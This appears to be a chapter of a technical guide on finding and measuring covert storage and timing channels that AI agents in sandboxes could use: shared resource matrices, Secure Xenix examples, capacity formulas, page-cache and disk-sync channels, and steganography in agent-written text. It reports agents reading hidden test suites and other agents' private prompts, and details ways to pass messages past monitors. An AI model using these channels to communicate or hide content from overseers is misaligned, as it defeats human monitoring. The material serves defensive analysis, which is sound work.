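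In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce nonleakage, a variant of noninterference that protects the stored contents of each partition, or isolated part of the system. The work took about 51 person-months and built on an earlier proof, which took around 25 person-years, that the code matched its specification. The attempt also exposed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last capability for it (a token that grants access) is deleted, so a partition that deleted its own capability could learn whether another partition still held one. The team left this part of the kernel unchanged and required system builders to keep a spare copy of each such capability where no partition could delete it.

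The result is strong evidence about storage channels inside the kernel, but it does not cover timing channels. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that proofs about information flow "can never be absolute", because they cover only the channels in the hardware model. *seL4 News* announced in 2026 that the confidentiality proof now covers 64-bit Arm processors. According to Heiser, the verification still applies only to single-core systems. seL4 also has no file system, so the directories, quotas and caches through which agents might communicate would belong to software running on top of it, and each would need its own proof.

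*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves noninterference for a simplified model of the agent itself, covering the programs that a language model writes and runs as its plan. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls the language model completely, provided the plan never marks untrusted data as trusted. Both attacks that succeeded in the paper's tests relied on a plan that did this. The simplified model also assumes that all data sources are inside the program, whereas a deployed agent works with files that other programs can change.

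## Finding the channels with a table of shared file attributes

Before 1983, most analysts found covert channels by thinking of examples. Kemmerer replaced this with the shared resource matrix, a table that pairs every operation a process can request with every attribute that processes share. An analyst can build it from an English description, a formal specification or program code. Kemmerer expected it to increase confidence that no channel had been missed, but did not claim that it guaranteed this. The table also gives others a record to check. According to Gligor, US government evaluators were not to accept an arbitrary, undocumented search that they could not repeat.

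### Building the table

The work has five steps:

1. List the operations that a process can request, such as reading or creating a file.
2. List the attributes of every resource that more than one process can reach.
3. In each cell, write R if the operation can reveal something about the attribute and M if it can modify the attribute.
4. Add indirect reads, where an operation reveals one attribute by way of another.
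5. Examine each attribute that has both an R and an M, and decide whether it could be a channel.

Young's University of Texas lecture slides, *Detecting Covert Channels*, include a small matrix for files. "Level" here means the file's secrecy level.

| Attribute | Read | Write | Destroy | Create |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | R | | M | M |
| Size | R | M | M | M |
| Level | R | | M | M |

Reading a file can reveal its size, its level and whether it exists. Of these, writing to the file can change only its size. Creating or destroying a file affects all three.

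The cell for create and existence depends on whether the caller can find out if the file already existed. In Young's system, create makes a new file if no file of that name exists anywhere, and otherwise does nothing. The file exists afterwards in either case, so Young reasons that the caller learns nothing about what was there before, and the cell gets no R. UC Davis' *Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026), another set of slides, has a similar matrix in which create fails visibly if the name is taken. The caller learns from the failure that the name is taken, so that cell has both an R and an M.

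Even when an operation fails silently, a later one can reveal the failure. In the Secure Ada Target, a design with secrecy levels, create gave no sign of whether it had worked. The UC Davis slides show that a low-level process could still find out, because it could read back what it wrote only if the file was its own. Kemmerer's way of filling in cells is more cautious than Young's and would have caught this. When working from an English description, Kemmerer treated words such as "set" and "replace" as signs of a modification, and "checks", "reads" and "if" as signs of a reference. An operation that creates a file only *if* the name is free therefore gets an R for existence.

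The fourth step looks for longer routes of the same kind. Kemmerer gives the example of a login operation that checks the password file and then updates a list of active users, which a second operation displays. The second operation never accesses the password file, but the way login changes the list might reveal something about a password. The analyst therefore adds an R for the password file under the second operation, and then has to check whether the list reveals anything.

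The analyst adds these marks mechanically. Wherever one operation reads an attribute that another modifies, the analyst copies the second operation's Rs to the first, and repeats this until no new marks appear. Kemmerer's main example has eight operations for reading, writing, opening and locking files. The write operation directly reads whether the file is locked and who holds the lock. The rule adds three more attributes, including the set of processes that have the file open, because the lock operation checks them before it grants a lock.

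### Sorting the candidates

An attribute with both an R and an M is only a place to look. Kemmerer gives each candidate one of four labels:

- **L, legal:** the policy already lets the sender pass information to the receiver, so the channel adds nothing.
- **N, nothing useful:** the receiver learns only what it knew already.
- **S, same process:** the sender and the receiver are one process.
- **P, potential:** information could pass in a direction that the policy forbids.

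All three rows of Young's matrix have both marks. Suppose the system follows the Bell-LaPadula rules and has two processes, High and Low. Low is allowed to signal High, so only signals from High to Low matter. Existence is a potential channel, because Low can discover that High has already used a name. Size and level are not potential channels as long as Low can learn them only by reading a file, because High may not write, create or destroy any file that Low may read.

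That conclusion depends on the list of operations. On Unix, a user who can reach a directory can usually see the sizes of the files in it, even those the user cannot open. Adding a column for listing files to the table therefore marks size as a potential channel. Most agents have a tool that lists files.

In Kemmerer's eight-operation system, five attributes had both marks. Kemmerer classified 28 references to them and found only four potential channels, each of which used either whether a file has a lock or which processes have it open. The second attribute is essentially the interlock that Lampson described ten years earlier. Kemmerer and colleagues also applied the method to a real system, a secure network front end, and its designers changed the system to block or slow the channels found.

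### File attributes to check for an agent

*An Insight to Covert Channels* (2013), a short survey, lists things that storage channels use, including file names, other file attributes, disk blocks, the queues of shared devices, and the status a file system returns when a requested file does not exist. The table below puts the main file attributes into Kemmerer's scheme. The details vary between operating systems, so an analyst has to confirm each row on the system being analyzed.

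| Attribute | What can modify it (M) | What can reveal it (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Name and existence | Creating, renaming or deleting a file | Listing the directory, or the result of opening or creating a file |
| Size | Writing to the file or shortening it | Listing the directory with details |
| Timestamps | Writing, setting the time directly and, on some systems, reading | Listing the directory with details |
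| Permissions | Changing the permissions | Listing with details, or a refusal |
| Lock | Locking and unlocking | Asking for the lock |
| Free disk space | Writing and deleting anywhere on the disk | Asking for the amount free, or a failed write |
| Remaining quota | Writing and deleting by anyone who shares the quota | Asking for the amount left, or a failed write |

The rows for last-read time and for free space and quotas are easy to get wrong. If a system records when someone last read a file, the read operation needs an M as well as an R, because an agent with read-only access can change that time and others can see the change. Free space and quotas belong to the disk or the account rather than to any one file, so checking permissions file by file will not reveal them.

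The list of operations needs the same care, because an agent with a shell can do much more than its file tools allow. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) measured how teams of coding agents work together in a test environment that did not confine them to their working directories. The agents opened the hidden test suite in 234 runs, another agent's private prompt in 129, and files from a different run in 18. The last two counts include only reads through the file tools, not the shell, so the true numbers could be higher.

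The table's columns can be the operating system calls through which shell commands reach local files. These calls form a finite set, whereas nobody can list every command a shell might run. Gligor analyses systems at this level and reports that about ten to forty calls could alter or view a typical Unix variable that served as a channel.

### Potential and real channels in Secure Xenix

A channel labeled P may still be impossible to use. Gligor calls a channel real only if a workable sequence of events lets the sender control the change and the receiver detect it. Many of the examples come from Secure Xenix, IBM's version of Unix with mandatory secrecy levels. Its storage channels fell into two families.

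Resource-exhaustion channels arise when users at different security levels share a limited resource. The sender either uses it up or leaves some free, and the receiver finds out by requesting some. In Secure Xenix, these resources included disk space, the table of open files and the table of inodes (the records Unix keeps about each file). In event-count channels, the sender changes a count, such as the number of free disk blocks or free inodes, and the receiver asks for the count or infers it from the result of another call. Disk space can be used for both kinds of channel, but a warning that goes off only when a disk is full would miss event-count channels, because they don't require anything to run out.

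An early design may not reveal exhaustion channels. Kemmerer's description of the set of processes that have a file open gives the set no maximum size. A programmer who implements the set will probably have to limit its size, and once it is full, the next process that tries to open the file gets an error. The analyst therefore has to revisit the matrix when the design is turned into code.

Gligor gives several reasons why a potential channel may not be real. The Unix call "fork", which starts a copy of a running process, alters the table of open files by raising the number of processes using each file. But it takes up no new space, so a sender cannot use it to fill the table. Other cases depend on the state of the system. The call that creates a file lowers the number of free inodes only if the file is new. If the file already exists, the call empties it, which can free disk blocks but leaves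 the number of free inodes unchanged. A matrix with one cell for "create" and "free inodes" does not distinguish these two cases.

Shared code can produce false candidates too. In Unix, the read and write calls both use one internal routine, and some information flows in that routine occur only during a write. An analyst who looks only at the routine would list those flows under both calls, although a read can never trigger them.

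The matrix also does not show the order in which operations must happen. Covert flow trees, a later method explained in the UC Davis slides, start from the goal of passing information through one attribute. They branch into the operations that could change that attribute and the ways a process could detect the change, directly or through another attribute. In an example with five operations, the tree for the lock yields four sequences. Two of them depend on whether another process can open the file, and someone who checked only the operation that reports locks would miss them.

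### The directory that only a low-level user can remove

The Unix directory channel is real, and each operation in it obeys the access rules. A high-level process cannot write to a low-level folder, so it cannot create a directory there, because that would add an entry to the folder. A low-level process has to create the directory and assign it the higher level. Gligor calls this an upgraded directory. High-level processes can then add and remove files in it, but its low-level creator cannot look inside.

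The same restriction applies to removing the directory. A high-level process can see whether the directory is empty but cannot delete it, because that would change the low-level parent. Only a low-level process can delete it, and Unix allows this only if the directory is empty. The success or failure of the low-level request therefore reveals whether the directory is empty, which only high-level processes may know.

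In a matrix, the attribute is whether the directory is empty. Creating and deleting files inside the directory modify this attribute, and trying to remove the directory reads it. Checking who may read and write each file would reveal nothing wrong, because the low-level process never reads the directory and the high-level process never writes below its own level.

Adopting the Multics rule would close the channel but could break existing programs. Gligor also considers hiding directories from users and eliminating upgraded directories, and concludes that either would change how Unix works just as much. A designer who wants to stay compatible with existing programs must therefore keep the channel and deal with it some other way.

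Other operations follow the same pattern. Gligor describes a system that refuses to disconnect a file system while any process is using part of it. If a low-level process asks to disconnect the file system, a refusal reveals that some process is using it. When filling in the matrix, an analyst should therefore look at every operation that can fail and identify whose data the system checked before refusing.

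### Information-flow analysis, and how often each method errs

Information-flow analysis works on the statements of a program or formal specification instead of a list of operations. When a statement copies *b* into *a*, information flows from *b* to *a*. If a program sets *w* to one value when *v* equals 3 and to another value otherwise, information flows from *v* to *w*, even though the program never copies *v*. The analyst assigns a secrecy level to each variable and requires that information never flow to a variable whose level is too low. A tool turns each flow into a formula for a theorem prover, and any formula the prover cannot prove may indicate a channel.

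A tool can do much of this work automatically and will find every storage channel in the text it analyses, but it raises many false alarms. Gligor reports that in an analysis of Honeywell's SCOMP system, 68 formulas could not be proven, and only 14 of the corresponding flows caused covert channels. A different tool flagged 117 flows in a twenty-line program, and all but one were false.

These errors arise because the variables behind covert channels often have no fixed level. One false alarm in Secure Xenix concerned a variable that recorded whether a message queue was in use. The formula could not be proven because the variable's level depended on which process was making the call. But the code prevented every illegal flow by checking the permissions of both the process that changed the variable and the process that read it. Millen recalls that specialists called such false alarms "formal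 flows".

The matrix avoids many of these false alarms because it does not require a level for each internal variable. It is also easier to start, since Millen notes that an analyst can fill one in from just a summary of a system's commands, although this is not advisable. Gligor shows why with a comparison, for three variables in Secure Xenix, between a matrix based on the reference manuals and an automated analysis of the source code. The manuals missed about half the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. Even for the operations the manuals did reveal, the automated analysis supplied more than half the marks.

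| Method | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Information-flow analysis | SCOMP | 68 unproven flows, of which 14 caused channels |
| Information-flow analysis | A twenty-line program | 117 flagged flows, of which 1 was real |
| Matrix based on manuals | Secure Xenix | About half of the operations missed for one variable and a third for another |

These figures come from a few systems of the 1980s, so they are a poor guide to the exact error rates on a modern system. But each method should still err in the same direction. Flow analysis raises false alarms that take time to dismiss, while a matrix based on manuals can miss a channel and leave it open without anyone knowing. Missed channels are a particular problem for hosted agent products, whose customers usually have the documentation but not the source code.

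Gligor and two colleagues developed a method that traces through the source code which kernel variables a user's process can alter or view, and applies the system's security rules only at the end. This avoids most false alarms, but applying it by hand to Secure Xenix took two programmer-years. A later tool automated much of the work. A person still had to decide which potential channels were real, but this took much less effort because there are usually far fewer potential channels than information flows.

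Analysts can also combine the two approaches. According to UC Davis, analysts studying the Secure Ada Target built a matrix by hand from a flow analysis of the design and found two channels, one that used the level assigned to an object and another that used its type.

Neither method helps much with timing channels. Kemmerer found one by adding two things to the matrix, a clock and an operation that lets a process give up the processor early. But Gligor considers the matrix no more effective for timing channels than examining each system call in turn, and Young presents it as a method for storage channels only.

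### When the shared resource is outside the operating system

Every method so far requires the analyst to know what the processes share. According to the UC Davis slides, the matrix is "comprehensive but incomplete" because it doesn't explain how to identify the shared resources. On a single computer, the analyst can start with the operating system's calls and tables. But two agents in separate sandboxes may have no files, locks or disk in common and still use the same package cache. To each sandbox's operating system, the cache is just a network connection, so a matrix of file operations would have no row for the names stored in the cache.

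Gligor's guide does not explicitly cover networks or distributed databases, but it describes the issues there as similar. An analyst can in principle extend Kemmerer's method to a network service by treating it as another system. The columns are requests such as fetching, listing and uploading, and the rows are whatever the service stores. The analyst then connects this matrix to the one for the sandbox, because an agent can copy what it learns from the service into a local file.

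Filling in the second matrix requires checking what each request actually does. If a cache keeps a copy of a package it fetches and shows that copy to others, the fetch operation needs an M, even though fetching sounds like a read. Permissions can also allow more than their purpose suggests. Wijk and colleagues found that, at OpenAI, the minimal permissions for installing packages also let agents create directories in the cache. An analyst who relied on the purpose of those permissions would have left out the most important mark. The service's manual might not have helped, since people write manuals mainly to explain intended uses.

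*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested this situation on a small scale. Four agents had access to a scratch store without being told it was shared, and models found and used one another's results within 20 steps. The agents did not seem to be writing for others to read. In one version of the test, GPT-6 Astra wrote to the store in all 50 trials when other agents could see it and in all 50 when they could not. Visibility also made little difference to how often agents wrote in other versions.

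These results suggest that an agent can pass on information just by saving its work where another agent will look, although Kemmerer assumed that using a channel requires the sender and receiver to collude. The matrix still applies, because its marks record what an operation can change or reveal, whatever the agent intends. The study recommends treating any cache, scratch directory or memory service that agents share as a communication channel by default. An analyst following this advice would give each one its own rows in the matrix before anyone has seen an agent use it to communicate.

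## Estimating how fast a file channel can carry information

After finding the real channels in a system, an analyst has to estimate how fast each can carry information. Gligor notes that most decisions about what to do with a channel depend on this figure. An estimate that is too low leaves data exposed, while one that is too high may lead designers to slow down operations that people need.

### Capacity, noise and other users

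In *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987), Millen connected noninterference to capacity, Claude Shannon's term for a channel's highest error-free rate. Millen treated a computer as a channel whose input is everything the sender does between two observations by the receiver. Mutual information measures how many bits the receiver learns, on average, from one observation. It depends on how often the sender uses each possible input, and the capacity is its largest possible value. Millen proved that the mutual information is zero if the sender is noninterfering with the receiver and acts independently of everyone else.

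The reverse is not true, and Millen showed this with a very small machine. It stores one bit, which everyone can see and which flips whenever anyone gives an input. A sender, a receiver and a third person use it. The sender interferes with the receiver, because one extra input changes what the receiver sees. But how much information gets through depends on the other inputs. If *q* is the probability that the number of inputs from everyone except the sender is even, the capacity in bits per observation is

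*C = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)*

If the receiver knows that nobody else has used the machine, *q* is 1 and the capacity is one bit. If the third person is equally likely to make an odd or even number of inputs, *q* is 0.5 and the capacity is zero, because the receiver sees a random bit whatever the sender does.

Gligor advises analysts not to count on a busy system to disrupt its covert channels. Other processes can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but the effect depends on the machine and its load, and a sender may be able to wait until the system is quiet. The person running the other processes may also be working with the receiver. The analyst should therefore calculate the rate as if the sender and receiver were alone on the system and the channel had no noise. Gligor also ignores the time the sender and receiver spend synchronizing, since they agree on their method privately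 and an analyst cannot predict it.

To turn bits per observation into bits per second, the analyst has to time the operations involved. The analyst should choose the fastest system calls that can change or reveal the attribute and would work in a real exchange. In Gligor's example, a Unix call that changes a file's size runs faster when it lengthens a file than when it shortens one. But lengthening a file this way does not change the number of free disk blocks, so the faster time is irrelevant to a channel that uses free blocks.

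Each bit also requires the processor to switch between the sender and the receiver at least twice. Switching times vary, so Gligor suggests measuring them perhaps a hundred thousand times and keeping the lowest value. The amount of memory in the machine can also change the results, so the analyst should record the configuration to let others repeat the measurements.

### Counting the possible messages

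In 1989, Millen published a method for calculating capacity from these times, and Gligor demonstrates it on two channels in Secure Xenix. The method counts how many different messages a sender could finish in a given time. If there are *N(t)* possible messages of length *t*, receiving one of them conveys log₂ *N(t)* bits. The capacity is the number of bits per unit of time for very long messages:

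*C = lim (log₂ N(t)) / t, as t → ∞*

The counting is manageable because, in most covert channels, the time each bit takes depends only on that bit and the one before it. The analyst can describe such a channel with two states and four transitions.

One of the two examples uses the inode table, Unix's table of file records. The sender leaves the table either full or with space in it. Gligor's timings come from an IBM PS/2, where opening a file took 12 milliseconds, closing one took 0.2 milliseconds, and switching between processes took 3 milliseconds.

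| Bit sent | Table before | Table after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Full | 18 ms |
| 0 | Full | Not full | 18.4 ms |
| 0 | Not full | Not full | 18.2 ms |
| 1 | Not full | Full | 30 ms |

Let *F(t)* be the number of different messages that last exactly *t* milliseconds and start with the table full, and let *G(t)* be the number that start with it not full. A message that starts with the table full must begin with either a 1, which takes 18 ms and leaves the table full, or a 0, which takes 18.4 ms and leaves space. What follows is a shorter message that starts from the new state. The same reasoning applies when the table starts with space in it, which gives two equations:

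*F(t) = F(t − 18) + G(t − 18.4)*

*G(t) = F(t − 30) + G(t − 18.2)*

Both counts grow exponentially as messages get longer. The analyst can therefore write *F(t) = A·x^t* and *G(t) = B·x^t*, where *x* is the factor by which the number of possible messages grows each millisecond. Substituting these into the equations and dividing by *x^t* gives:

*A(1 − x^(−18)) = B·x^(−18.4)*

*B(1 − x^(−18.2)) = A·x^(−30)*

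When the analyst multiplies the two equations together, *A* and *B* cancel:

*(1 − x^(−18))(1 − x^(−18.2)) = x^(−48.4)*

The largest solution is *x* ≈ 1.03356, so the number of possible messages grows by about 3.4% per millisecond and doubles about every 21 milliseconds. Each doubling adds one bit, so the capacity is log₂ *x*, or about 0.0476 bits per millisecond (47.6 bits per second).

### A quicker formula, and when it falls short

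Tsai and Gligor had published a simpler estimate in 1988:

*B = 1 / (Tr + Ts + 2Tcs)*

*Tr* is the average time to read a bit and prepare for the next one, *Ts* is the average time to set a bit, and *Tcs* is the time to switch between processes. For the inode table, these add up to 12.1 + 3.05 + 6 = 21.15 milliseconds, which gives 47.3 bits per second.

That total is also the plain average of the four times in the table, so the formula gives the rate for a sender who uses all four transitions equally often. A sender who uses the quicker ones more often can achieve a higher rate, but the gain is very small here because three of the four take almost the same time.

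The gain is much larger for Gligor's other example, the directory that a low-level user can delete only when it is empty. On the PS/2, a failed attempt to delete it took about three seconds. A successful deletion, including creating a new directory for the next bit, took less than half a second. The four transitions took 3,026, 468, 446 and 3,056 milliseconds, and the simple formula gives 0.572 bits per second.

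For Millen's method, the guide gives a maximum rate of 0.512 bits per second. This cannot be right, because it is lower than the simple estimate, which the channel can achieve. The guide also gives the root, *x* = 1.00051598, which solves the equation for this channel. Its logarithm gives 0.744 bits per second, so the error is arithmetical, and the correct rate is 30% higher than the simple estimate. To reach it, a sender would use the slow signal only about a fifth of the time. Each signal would then carry about 0.73 bits instead of one, but would take an average of one second instead of 1.75.

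According to Gligor, the two methods differed by at most 20% in Secure Xenix when a 0 and a 1 took similar times to send. They can differ much more after a designer adds a delay to only some of a channel's operations, such as those that return an error. The directory channel has this imbalance even without an added delay. An analyst can spot the imbalance by comparing the slowest transition with the fastest. The slowest takes 1.7 times as long as the fastest in the inode table and nearly seven times as long in the directory channel.

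The simple formula also includes a multiplier for encoding, which Gligor sets to 1 in most practical cases, meaning one bit per exchange. That suits a lock, which is either held or free. But it would have been far too low for the package cache at OpenAI, where an agent could put a whole sentence into the name of one directory. The estimate therefore depends on how many different values the sender can give an attribute in one operation, as well as how long the operation takes.

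### Channels used together, and messages left behind

A sender and receiver can use several channels together, as aggregated channels. To estimate their total rate, Gligor sets the switching time to zero, because the parties can pass many bits each turn, and adds the rates of channels that run in parallel. Without switching, the average time per bit for the inode table channel falls to 15.15 milliseconds, and the simple estimate rises to 66 bits per second. Two such channels in parallel would carry 132 bits per second, nearly three times the original figure for one. The Orange Book does not require evaluators to consider aggregation, but Gligor recommends it when assessing the threat where the system will run.

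Some channels, which Gligor calls transient, carry a fixed amount of data and then stop working. Capacity normally describes a channel that can run indefinitely, so it is a poor measure of transient channels, but they still matter if the fixed amount is large. The same problem arises when an agent leaves data for a later run. That run may start a week later, which makes the average rate tiny, but it can still read the whole message. For such channels, an analyst should estimate how much data one run can leave behind, as well as the rate.

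Users normally see file times only in whole seconds, but NTFS, the usual Windows file system, stores them in steps of 100 nanoseconds, and the Linux file systems ext4 and btrfs use steps of one nanosecond. In *Time is on my side* (2016), Neuner, Voyiatzis and colleagues found that the unseen part of a file's times can hold one to nine bytes of hidden data, depending on the file system and how people use it. Their own design for NTFS used six bytes. Older file systems such as FAT32, which records times in steps of two seconds or more, leave no room for hidden data of this kind.

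To estimate the total capacity, the researchers collected timestamps from 22 million files and directories on 70 NTFS volumes. They excluded system files, because an inspector might have a record of their original timestamps, and files whose timestamps had only zeros in the fractions of a second. About 11 million remained. At six bytes each, they could hold a little under one megabyte per volume, about the length of a long novel in plain text. Error correction and keeping the pieces in order would take up some of that space. In the researchers' tests, writing took about 75 seconds regardless of the amount of data, and reading took between 20 and 60 seconds.

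Overwriting the times destroys the message, but also destroys information that backup programs and investigators may need. Detecting the message is harder. Neuner and colleagues argue that encrypted data would look like ordinary fractions of a second, because those are evenly spread. However, they support this with a statistical test whose printed p-value is 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which would normally mean that the fractions are *not* evenly spread. According to the abstract of *Timestamp Hiccups* (2017) on the research site CPS-VO, Neuner and three co-authors found that different storage devices and interfaces produce different patterns of timestamps, and they proposed ways to identify manipulated ones.

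### Waiting for the disk

Computers have become much faster since Gligor's measurements. *Sync+Sync* (Jiang and Wang, 2023) found that a program asking the system to make sure a file was safely stored on one solid-state drive waited only 21 microseconds. The wait rose to 43 microseconds when another program was making the same request for an unrelated file. The requests delay each other because the file system records changes in a single sequence and the drive can handle a limited number of requests at once.

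This delay is the basis of a timing channel between programs that share no files. With the two programs on one drive, Jiang and Wang measured 20,000 bits per second, with about 0.4% of the bits wrong. If each bit has a probability *p* of arriving wrong, the capacity is the raw rate multiplied by

*1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)*

This is the same expression as in Millen's small machine, where other people's inputs caused the errors. For the disk channel, it gives a capacity of about 19,200 bits per second. Sending faster lowers the capacity. When Jiang and Wang raised the raw rate to 25,000 bits per second, 43% of the bits were wrong and the capacity fell to about 330 bits per second.

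They also tested how well common forms of isolation work:

- **Containers** made almost no difference. They isolate programs but rely on the host's file system.
- **Separate partitions** on one drive did not help when they used ext4 and XFS. The channel failed between ext4 and btrfs, because btrfs does not make the drive save anything if the file hasn't changed.
- **Virtual machines**, which each run their own operating system, reduced the maximum to about 1,200 bits per second.

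Other activity on the drive raised the error rate by very different amounts. A simulated file server with eight threads raised it from 0.4% to 1.8%. A simulated mail server, which constantly makes sure its files are stored, raised it to 67%. Even when the sender slowed to about 830 bits per second, the error rate with the mail server running was still 38%.

Jiang and Wang treat a channel as having zero capacity when more than half the bits are wrong. But the formula gives the same capacity for an error rate of 67% as for 33%, because a receiver could invert every bit. Their figure of zero may therefore be too low. In any case, a mail server is not busy all the time, which is Gligor's reason for ignoring noise.

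Jiang and Wang reported the channel to the security teams of Linux, Microsoft and Apple. An ext4 feature meant to reduce this kind of waiting did not stop the channel. Their most direct recommendation is that programs that must not communicate should not share a machine, and especially not a drive, although they also sent a signal between two drives. *I Know What You Sync* (2024) describes a related channel between two ordinary processes on one ext4 file system. It uses a request that stores every changed file on the file system instead of just one.

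### Files that are already in memory

Operating systems keep recently used pieces of files in spare memory, called the page cache, so that programs do not have to wait for the disk. Reading a file can change which pieces are in the cache, so a sender can use the cache's contents to signal without write permission. The Multics demonstration of around 1976 relied on the same effect.

In *Page Cache Attacks* (2019), Gruss, Kraft and colleagues measured an average transfer rate of 7.04 kilobytes per second on Linux, or about 56,000 bits per second. Fewer than one bit in three million was wrong. On two Windows machines, they averaged 100 and 273 kilobytes per second.

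The Linux test is especially relevant to agents because the sender and receiver ran in separate sandboxes. These were configured to block network traffic and outgoing messages between processes, and to allow only reading from the file system. They had no measurable effect on the channel, because both programs could still read the same large files, such as a web browser's, and both used the host's page cache. An agent whose sandbox makes the whole disk readable but restricts writing would be in a similar position.

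Microsoft and the Linux security team told the researchers that they would issue patches. Since 2019, Linux has restricted the system call the researchers used. Only programs that could modify a file, or that have administrator privileges, can now use the call to see which pieces of that file are in memory. This protects the system files that everyone can read.

In *Eviction Notice* (2026), Neela, Juffinger and colleagues showed that the patch had closed only one route. They found others that worked on fully updated versions of Linux. Their fastest channel averaged 37.7 kilobytes per second (about 300,000 bits per second), over five times the 2019 rate, with fewer than three bits in a million wrong. On five other machines, they measured between 31.8 and 73.1 kilobytes per second.

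The increase came mainly from speeding up one slow step. In 2019, checking whether a piece of a file was in memory took about two microseconds on Linux, but clearing it from memory so that the parties could use it again took about 150 milliseconds. Neela and colleagues found a way to clear it in about a microsecond. In Gligor's terms, they cut the time needed to prepare for the next bit. Gligor tells analysts to use the fastest operation, but they may not know of it, so a rate measured on a complex system can be too low even if the analyst made no mistake.

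Another technique from the same paper shows how much a small error rate can reduce capacity. It sent 34.6 kilobytes per second with 1.8% of the bits wrong, and the paper gives its capacity as 33.9, which is roughly the rate after subtracting the wrong bits. But the receiver doesn't know which bits are wrong, so the sender needs more redundancy than this subtraction allows for. The capacity formula for bit errors, which the paper also uses, gives about 30 kilobytes per second.

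In February 2025, Linux developers mitigated the vulnerability in the system call behind the fastest channel (CVE-2025-21691). The container software Docker also disables the call by default. These measures do not hide the page cache completely. From inside an ordinary Docker container, the researchers still detected all five times that another container started a shell. They conclude that fixing individual calls is not enough.

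Channel rates can differ greatly between systems, so an analyst should measure the actual deployment instead of borrowing a published rate. *A Case Study on Covert Channel Establishment via Software Caches* (2015) describes a channel through the file cache of a high-assurance system, again between processes that used different files. With a 2-megabyte cache, it reliably carried 2 bits per second, about 150,000 times slower than the fastest channel that Neela and colleagues measured on their main test machine. Clearing the cache at fixed intervals disrupted the channel. In containers, the measurements should include pseudo-files, through which the kernel reports things like memory use, because some of them may describe the whole machine rather than just the container.

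| Attribute | Setting | Rate | Bits wrong | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second in file times (Neuner and colleagues) | NTFS volumes | Up to 6 bytes stored per file | Not a continuous channel | Overwriting the times removes the data |
| Time taken to store a file (Jiang and Wang) | Programs or containers on one drive | 20,000 bits/s | About 0.4% | Reported to Linux, Microsoft and Apple |
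| Presence in memory, Linux (Gruss and colleagues) | Separate sandboxes | 56,000 bits/s | Under 0.00003% | Linux restricted the call in 2019 |
| Presence in memory, Windows (Gruss and colleagues) | Two processes | 0.8 and 2.2 million bits/s | Under 0.000006% | Microsoft promised a patch in 2019 |
| Presence in memory, Linux (Neela and colleagues) | Two processes | 300,000 bits/s | Under 0.0003% | Fastest route mitigated in 2025, others still worked |

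### How the rates apply to agents

The rates in the table come from tests of ordinary programs, not AI agents. An agent that sent each bit with a separate tool call would be much slower, sending 0.2 bits per second at one call every five seconds. But an agent with a shell can usually run programs, and a program sends at the same speed whether a person or an agent starts it, so the measured rates are suitable estimates for that agent. For an agent with only file tools, the number of calls it can make and the amount of data it can put into each are better guides.

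Even slow channels can carry valuable data. In 1999, Millen pointed out that someone's most valuable information might be a 512-bit encryption key, and asked how long it would stay secret at one bit per second. The whole key would leak in less than nine minutes. An agent sending 0.2 bits per second would need about 43 minutes, and many agent runs last much longer than that. The disk channel could send the key in about a fortieth of a second.

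The attributes these channels use can also reveal information when nobody is trying to send any. Capacity still limits how much can leak this way, but it is a poor measure of how valuable the leaked information is. Gruss and colleagues attacked phpMyFAQ, a web application that generated temporary passwords from the time of day. By watching the page cache, they worked out to within a few milliseconds when it had generated a password. This left about 4,000 possible passwords, and the real one was among them in 85% of their tests. Because a single observation was enough to make the password guessable, an analyst who looked only at bits per second could have dismissed the leak as negligible. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

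## Messages hidden in the text and code an agent writes

The channels measured so far use properties of a file other than its contents, such as its timestamps, its locks or its presence in memory. Even if a deployment normalised all file metadata, an agent could still hide a second message inside a report or program it is allowed to write. Lampson's bill was a channel of this kind. Such steganography is harder to search for than a channel that uses a lock or a quota. An analyst can list a lock's few states in a table, but a page of text has a vast number of possible versions, many of which look equally ordinary.

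### The prisoners' problem

In a 1984 paper, Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories in the US, described two accomplices in separate cells who need to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages only if the warden can read everything in them, so they have to hide the plan inside messages that look innocent. *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) explains that the story was a way to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The US and the Soviet Union wanted to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, how many missiles there were but not where they were. Each country therefore had to check that the other's equipment was not secretly sending out more.

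A passive warden only reads the messages, and succeeds by noticing that one contains something hidden. An active warden also changes messages before passing them on, which can destroy a hidden message without detecting it. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased, which suggested that the exact word had mattered.

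The theory usually assumes that the warden knows how the prisoners hide their messages and lacks only their secret key. Someone reviewing an agent's files rarely knows the method, so they will generally do worse than the warden in the results below.

### Measuring how visible a hidden message is

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the passive warden's task as a choice between two explanations for a text: either it is ordinary, or it carries a message. Let *C(x)* be the probability that an ordinary text is *x*, and *S(x)* the probability that a message-bearing text is *x*. The relative entropy between them, added up over every possible text, is

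*D = Σ C(x) log₂ [C(x) / S(x)]*

*D* is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Cachin then calls the system perfectly secure, because reading the text doesn't help the warden guess whether it contains a hidden message. If *D* is at most some number ε, the system is ε-secure.

The warden can err by accusing an innocent sender or by missing a hidden message. Cachin proves that a warden who never accuses an innocent sender will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−*D*).

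Suppose an agent can write a report in either of two equally acceptable forms. It normally chooses the first 60% of the time, but when it is hiding messages it chooses each form half the time. The relative entropy is

*D = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits*

Since 2^(−0.029) is about 0.98, a warden who never accuses falsely will miss at least 98% of the messages. Here the warden will miss all of them, because both forms also occur in ordinary reports and so neither proves that a message is hidden.

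The warden catches the sender more often with more reports and some tolerance for false accusations. If the choices are independent and the warden accepts a 5% rate of false accusations, the binomial distribution gives a 38% chance of missing the sender after 100 reports and about a one-in-a-million chance after 1,000. Writing a lot therefore makes an agent much easier to catch if its hiding is slightly imperfect, but the extra text doesn't help the warden if the hiding is perfect.

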